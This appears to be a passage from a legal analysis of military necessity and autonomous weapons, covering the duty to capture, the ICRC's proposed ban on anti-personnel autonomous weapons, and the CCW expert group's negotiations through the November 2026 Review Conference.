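A commander who leaves the sentry running overnight must consider, before switching it on, the deserter who arrives with his hands up, the farmer looking for a lost goat, and the wounded intruder who cannot call out. The commander does not know who will come, but can foresee that such people might. A fence could keep out the farmer, but it would not protect an enemy soldier who cuts through it, is shot, and then wants to surrender.

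This reasoning also prevents a misuse of the Rendulic Rule, which forbids judging a commander by information that came to light later. If the relevant time is ten o'clock, the commander might use the rule to plead ignorance of everything that happened at two. But it is obvious at ten that a man who is shot may be helpless, so not knowing about the particular man is no excuse.

Read literally, the ICRC's demand that users ensure the lawfulness of "any and all possible strikes" seems too strict. An artillery crew cannot be certain that nobody will surrender while a shell is in the air, and Schmitt mentions a navy missile with a range of more than 100 nautical miles. But those weapons reach their targets within minutes, while far more can change during the eight hours the sentry remains active. The ICRC also frames its conclusion about human targets in terms of risk, finding it difficult to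 envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand distinction, define the weapons too broadly and overlook how armed forces are developing and using them. This may be a fair response to Human Rights Watch's prediction that no such weapon could ever tell soldiers from civilians. It is a weaker response to the ICRC, which is also concerned about soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight, since a weapon could correctly identify their uniforms and still kill them.

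This danger grows when the weapons are used in large numbers. The ICRC argues that deploying swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may amount to denying quarter, because the attacker could expect them to leave no survivors. The Hague Regulations ban declarations of no quarter with no exception for necessity, so a commander could not defend such an attack by saying the swarm was indispensable.

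### Kill or capture

The dispute over whether troops must capture an enemy when they safely can is older than the debate over autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) mostly concerns when civilians lose their protection from attack by joining in the fighting. Section IX, however, covers the force troops may use against people they may lawfully attack, and limits it to what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances.

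Section IX opposes killing people, or denying them a chance to surrender, when there is manifestly no need for lethal force, but it does not require troops to take extra risks to capture an armed enemy. One of Melzer's examples is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and phones targeting information to an air force. If the other side firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to seize the civilian without additional danger.

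The ICRC presents the *Guidance* as its institutional position on how to interpret existing law, not as an attempt to change binding rules. Several of the experts it consulted disagreed with the result. Schmitt (2010) recalls in his critique, *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, that he took part throughout the project but withdrew his name when he saw the final draft.

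W. Hays Parks, a Pentagon expert on the law of war, rejected Section IX outright in a 2010 article whose title included the words "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". Schmitt and Thurnher cite him for the contrary view. In their summary of its reasoning, an enemy can avoid death by surrendering, and the ban on killing people who surrender is the right rule for such cases. On this view, an enemy who can still fight and has not surrendered remains a target, even if he would be easy to capture.

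The American law professor Ryan Goodman defends a limited duty to capture. In his view, IHL requires troops to use the least harmful means only in narrow circumstances, where killing is plainly unnecessary to put the enemy out of action. He relies largely on the history of treaty rules, including the ban on unnecessary suffering and the protection of people hors de combat.

Goodman's approach has an advantage over Section IX, which relies heavily on the general principles of necessity and humanity. If the duty to capture comes from treaty rules, Hayashi's objection to "counter-Kriegsräson" does not apply, because the killing would break a rule and not merely be unnecessary. However, the treaty rules may not impose this duty. The Pentagon's *Manual* supports Parks, since it treats attacks on enemy combatants as generally necessary by their nature.

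The three views lead to different results for the sentry's second shot:

| Intruder's condition | Parks | Section IX | Goodman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurt or pretending, still armed and dangerous to approach | May fire unless he surrenders | May fire unless he surrenders | May fire unless he surrenders |
| Slightly wounded, and guards can safely detain him | May fire unless he surrenders | Must not kill him | Must not kill him if this is plainly unnecessary |
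| Seriously wounded and defenceless | Must not fire | Must not fire | Must not fire |

On Parks's view, the sentry has to recognise surrender and incapacity, which is already hard. Under a duty to capture, whether it may fire would also depend on whether guards are close by, whether the man can reach a weapon, and how dangerous it would be to approach him. A sentry could therefore meet Parks's standard and still fire unlawfully under Section IX.

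A duty to capture may also be stricter for a robot than for a soldier, because the robot has no life to protect. It could keep its gun pointed at a man and play a recorded order to lie still until guards arrived. If it can do this safely, there is less excuse for killing him. The argument from least force therefore supports particular designs, such as a sentry with a loudspeaker and a setting that makes it wait, rather than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

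A commander might try to escape the duty by posting the sentry where no guards could reach the intruder in time. The rule on precautions would not prevent this because, as Schmitt describes it, the duty to choose the less harmful weapon protects civilians, not enemy fighters. Section IX concerns force in the prevailing circumstances and might not apply to the earlier decision to post no guards.

### Krishnan's warning

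Human Rights Watch also fears that military necessity could favour autonomous weapons. It quotes Armin Krishnan, who wrote in a 2009 book on killer robots that once armies introduce the weapons widely, "it becomes a matter of military necessity to use them", because they could prove far superior to anything else. Krishnan thought this could lead to the complete automation of war, and suggested that states might have to restrict or prohibit the weapons from the beginning. Human Rights Watch agrees that the danger justifies a pre-emptive restriction.

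Within two paragraphs, Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not comply with military necessity and that using them could become a military necessity. Both claims can be true only if "necessity" means something different in each. In the sentry example it means a legal limit on force, whereas Krishnan uses it to mean the pressure on an army to match its enemy.

Krishnan's warning is not evidence of a legal flaw in the weapons. Competitive pressure cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, as the tribunal told List when he pleaded a shortage of troops, and a lawful attack does not need that pressure to justify it.

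The warning is more persuasive as a reason to act early. Two hostile states might each prefer that neither had machines for hunting infantry, but hate to be the only one without them. Both could renounce the machines with little sacrifice before either built them. Once one state had them, the other's generals would call their own programme necessary, and neither government would want to disarm first. The ICRC describes a similar problem with anti-personnel mines, which some military powers are reluctant to renounce before their potential adversaries do. In June 2026 the ICRC warned that the risks of autonomous weapons would be far harder to contain once the weapons were widely deployed.

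The historical evidence for acting early is mixed. The ICRC considers the bans on exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995 the most successful, and attributes this to their timing. But states gave up little in either case, so the bans might also have succeeded later. The ICRC's own history includes late successes, such as curbs on chemical weapons and a large fall in mine victims since the 1997 treaty. If Krishnan is right that autonomous weapons will be far superior, states will find them harder to renounce than exploding bullets, even if they act now.

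### A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons

Overton (2026) reported in November, in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, that governments had still not agreed on binding rules after 13 years of UN talks. On 3 December 2026, an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog called for an urgent return to one proposal, a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The title of the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) emphasizes who makes the decision, not whether the force is necessary.

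The ICRC's position statement, ICRC (2022), bases its case for the ban on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and on the rules that protect civilians and combatants hors de combat. The longer legal paper adds the precedent of land mines. States first restricted mines in 1980, and in 1996 they tightened the rules by requiring, for example, fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. The following year most states decided that this was not enough and banned mines that a person sets off, while anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. The ICRC would likewise ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others, allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

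Military necessity plays a small part in the case against autonomous weapons. The ICRC writes that weapons whose effects users cannot predict or limit upset the "balance of military necessity and humanity" on which IHL depends. Schmitt would leave that balance to states, and a treaty would respect this condition because states would be making the change themselves. They could ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons without showing that the weapons are useless, as long as they think the harm outweighs the gain. Necessity matters mainly in judging how much military advantage they would give up. The ICRC observes that armies now typically use autonomous weapons against objects, so they would lose little at present from a ban limited to human targets. They would lose more if they came to rely on such weapons against infantry.

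The principle of humanity provides a better legal basis for a ban than military necessity does. Its protection of people hors de combat is more relevant than its ban on unnecessary suffering, which covers only the injury a weapon causes. A soldier can surrender or collapse in a second, and a machine may fail to detect it. But if engineers built a weapon that recognised surrender and wounds as reliably as a good soldier does, much of the legal case for a complete ban would disappear.

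The argument from dignity would still apply to that weapon. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed their call for a treaty in August 2026, an ICRC expert said that anti-personnel weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) quoted Guterres calling it "morally repugnant" for machines to take a life without human control and judgement. In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany also opposes autonomous weapons, even if they follow the rules of war better than people do.

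Human Rights Watch illustrates what might be lost with the example of a child who points a gun at a soldier. Shooting the child might be lawful, but the soldier may think of his own children, hold fire and look for another way out. Military necessity permits force but does not require it, so the law leaves room for mercy that a machine built only to follow the rules would not show. Kevin Jon Heller is sceptical of such appeals. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he defends his criticism of how opponents compare humans with machines and invoke "humanity" in war. The survey of American troops that Arkin cites gives his scepticism some support, because many soldiers admitted to little respect for civilians.

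The argument from dignity also needs a legal basis. Human Rights Watch proposes the Martens clause, which refers to the dictates of public conscience. It cites a survey that Arkin helped conduct, in which more than half of participants found killing by an autonomous robot unacceptable in both open warfare and covert operations. Arkin cautioned that the sample made the results descriptive, so they are weak evidence of what the public conscience dictates. A treaty would avoid this problem, because states can ban a weapon on moral grounds without proving that it is already illegal.

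The argument from dignity also fits the proposed ban imperfectly. Under the ICRC's scheme, an autonomous weapon could still select a tank by its shape or heat and kill the four soldiers inside without anyone having chosen them. Supporters of the ban can reply that the weapon targets a vehicle and not a human body, but that difference probably matters little to the crew. The distinction between people and objects makes better sense as a way to reduce mistakes, since a tank is easier to identify than a soldier who is trying to surrender.

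## Military necessity in the UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all the parties despite its name, does most of the work.

### The balance in guiding principle (k)

Principle (k), the last of the eleven guiding principles that the parties adopted in 2019, describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the issue and as a convention that "seeks to strike a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations". The Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states led by France and Germany, attached the principles to a declaration of its own.

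The Convention itself does not say this. Its preamble recalls that the right to choose weapons is not unlimited and that IHL prohibits unnecessary suffering, and it includes a Martens clause, but it never mentions military necessity. The nearest wording is in the protocols on mines and incendiary weapons, under which the feasibility of a precaution depends on all the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Principle (k) is therefore a later description of the Convention, but a fair one, since both protocols restrict a weapon without banning it.

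The principle also links the balance between military and humanitarian needs to the choice of forum. If weighing the two is the CCW's purpose, a government that fears a stricter treaty can argue that autonomous weapons should be discussed only there. The GGE's 2023 mandate likewise placed its work "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention".

Article 36 replies that states can bring military and humanitarian considerations to any forum, and that principle (k) calls the CCW "an" appropriate framework, not "the" appropriate forum. Both points are correct, but the forum does change how states decide. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single government that thinks a proposal would harm its interests too much can block it for everyone.

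By 2026, defenders of the CCW were giving other reasons for keeping the talks there. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting that September, records Russia calling the CCW the best possible platform and discussion elsewhere counterproductive. India, Japan and South Korea stressed that the major powers take part. Japan came closest to principle (k) when it asked for balanced discussions of "humanitarian and security considerations". South Africa wanted treaty negotiations but also warned against moving them out of the CCW, so support for the CCW is not always a delaying tactic. The UN produces these transcripts by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so they are more reliable for a state's position than for its exact words.

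### The rolling text

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked on a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for a possible instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised it as the talks went on. The United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) reproduces an early version, which refers to distinction, precautions and proportionality. Delegations asked for clear references to these three principles, and some also wanted a Martens clause. The summary of that debate records no request to add military necessity.

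The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, does not name military necessity either. It permits the use of autonomous weapons only if they comply with IHL, and it singles out distinction, proportionality and precautions. It covers necessity only indirectly, through the ban on unnecessary suffering, but refers to humanity by name in a Martens clause.

On Schmitt's account, states have already built military necessity into the rules, so a text that requires compliance with the rules covers it. Its omission as a separate requirement therefore does not show that humanity prevailed over necessity. The omission also left unresolved the dispute between Parks and Melzer over whether troops must capture an enemy when they safely can, which a separate requirement would have reopened.

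Apart from "unnecessary suffering", the word "necessary" occurs only once in the December text. A state could keep autonomous weapons that break IHL, for training and developing countermeasures, but "only in the minimum quantity necessary". This standard is strict, close to Lieber's "indispensable", but it applies to stockpiles rather than attacks.

### The report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in a meeting that ran into the early hours of the next day. The main differences from the December text are these:

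| Subject | December 2025 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | A "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components | A combination "operating together" |
| Effect | Can identify, select and engage a target | Must be capable of doing so in a way that results in loss of life |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | Narrowed to IHL |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
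| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if a system cannot comply with IHL | Paragraph removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Targets | Restricted to military objects | Restriction gone by the July draft |

Several of these entries rest on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but governments confirm part of its account. Panama regretted the loss of the ethical considerations, and Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch describes the applicable law slightly more narrowly than in den Bosch did in his own summary, where he spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict".

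The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records the chair's explanation for cutting the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He told delegations that some could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

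A demand that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable appeared in the early text of 2024, was missing in December 2025, returned in the draft of July 2026 and was left out of the final report. Some delegations had objected that these are not agreed terms of IHL. That is true, but a commander cannot judge whether a weapon's attacks will be proportionate without being able to predict what it will do.

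The lost restriction on targets matters most for the balance between necessity and humanity. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore the limit to objects that are military by nature. Its example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus is a lawful target during the journey, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. A ban on using autonomous weapons against such targets would put armies at a military disadvantage, because their enemies move much of their ammunition in ordinary lorries and over bridges that civilians also use. States could have openly debated whether they need autonomous weapons for those targets or whether a pilot could choose them.

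The new definition may also cover more than its critics wanted. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, gives the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. Under the old wording, the station was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser, and Sari thinks parts of a network might now count as part of the weapon merely because they can contribute to an attack. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed.

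The chair also put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A ship's gun designed to shoot down missiles could therefore fall under the definition if it can also shoot down crewed aircraft. This would not make the gun unlawful, but the report does not exempt missile defence on the ground of purpose, even though the argument from necessity is strongest for that use.

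### What governments argued

In their statements at these September meetings, Russia, the United States, India, Turkey and Austria referred to existing law, the usefulness of the weapons, security or urgency, but none of them appealed to military necessity.

Russia came closest to an argument about need, but it addressed the need for new rules rather than the need for the weapons. It saw no convincing case for additional preventive restrictions, held that existing law applies in full, and spoke of the weapons' big advantages. It accepted that human control is important for compliance but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Lieber's test required the army using force to justify it, whereas Russia expected those who want to restrict the weapons to justify the restrictions. Russia's approach is defensible as a statement of current law, but it does not justify leaving the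 law unchanged.

The United States used the word "necessity" in a different sense, praising the GGE for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment" in complying with IHL. It deliberately put "human" before "judgment" and not before "control". Delegations had disagreed in 2024 about whether to write "human" before "control", and the United States had earlier denied that IHL requires "human control" as such. It now asked for several more years of talks, with technical and legal subgroups, to work out how existing rules apply.

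Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations, according to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the session. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it read every "must" in the text as referring only to a state's existing duties. It added that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument, and that "control" did not mean constant direct control by a person.

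India told the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities", asked for further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. This is the closest of the five to a claim of military need, but India did not say which autonomous weapons its situation requires or against what targets.

Israel focused on the definition of autonomous weapons. In another United Nations transcript, it welcomes a reference to lethal force but calls the phrase "functionally integrated" ambiguous and potentially too broad. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) dropped that phrase, although Sari reads the replacement wording as broader.

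Austria urged quick action. It told the preparatory meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing, and called for a protocol that draws "the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Pakistan also stressed urgency in November, saying that the decision before the Review Conference would determine whether the Convention remained credible.

The governments that resisted a treaty could have made a fairly good argument that autonomous weapons are a military necessity in missile defence, and a weaker one based on jamming. They had little reason to make either argument, because a state that can block a decision by withholding its consent does not have to prove military necessity.

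### Blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines

The CCW's treatment of two earlier weapons shows how well it strikes the balance that principle (k) describes. In 1995 its parties agreed on a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. The parties kept the military uses of lasers that they wanted. The protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect of a lawful military use, such as finding the range of a target or disabling an enemy's optical equipment. Article 36 adds that the ban clearly did not hold back civilian technology, which some delegations now worry that rules on autonomous weapons would do.

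A comparable bargain on autonomous weapons might allow missile defence and ban machines that target people. But delegates in 1995 could define the forbidden weapon by the injury it was designed to cause. A single drone may be able to attack both a radar and an infantryman, so a ban would have to govern its software and use as well as its design.

Anti-personnel mines were a harder case because armies already had millions of them and considered them useful. The CCW parties tightened the rules on mines in 1996 but could not agree to go further, so Canada and other governments took the issue outside the Convention and completed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. The treaty clearly prohibits anti-personnel mines, but several of the largest military powers, including the United States, Russia, China and India, have never joined it.

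In 1996 the ICRC tested the claim of need with a study of the mines' military use in 26 conflicts since 1940, written by a retired British brigadier. It found that the mines had usually had little or no effect on the outcome of the fighting, even when armies laid them on a massive scale, and that the harm to civilians far outweighed their limited usefulness. Nobody at the GGE has done a comparable study of autonomous weapons, and it would be difficult to do one while there are few wars to examine.

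Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. They gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They cited the growing threat from Russia, and the Polish and Baltic defence ministers wanted their forces to have more flexibility and freedom of choice. The ministers were claiming that the mines are useful, which does not prove that they are indispensable. Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, but they also contained anti-vehicle mines and were covered by artillery and drones, so it is hard to say how much the banned anti-personnel mines contributed.

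The treaty contains no exception for military necessity. A party may withdraw with six months' notice, but the drafters provided that a party at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. The five governments that left were at peace and followed this procedure. Ukraine had a far more pressing need than Finland, but it was at war and could not leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, a step the treaty does not provide for.

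### The Review Conference of November 2026

The UN General Assembly had called on the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations". By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported such negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. The decision on whether to negotiate was left to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

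The UN conference ended in the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. The parties agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times with Belga, 2026). This fell well short of the binding ban that many of them wanted. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) describes the result more modestly, as more talks without a firm commitment. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (Agence France-Presse, in The New Indian Express, 2026) counts the United States and Russia among the reluctant states that possess the technology.

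The most detailed account of the bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold of the organisation Lex International, who supports a treaty. It describes a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority backed early in the week. By Thursday evening delegates had put the proposal's main provisions in square brackets, the usual mark of disagreement. Under one draft, the new instrument would mainly have clarified or codified existing law and developed new rules only "where necessary". That draft made necessity a condition for making law, as Russia's statement in September had done.

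During the last night the majority gave up one term after another. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference was gone.

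The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. Løvold calls this a failure and blames both powers in his headline, although the final objections he describes are Russia's. The agencies' reports support the main point, that the conference made no commitment to binding rules. The new mandate goes further than the GGE's last one, which covered only "elements of an instrument". But any party can still refuse to give the finished text legal force without having to show that it needs autonomous weapons.
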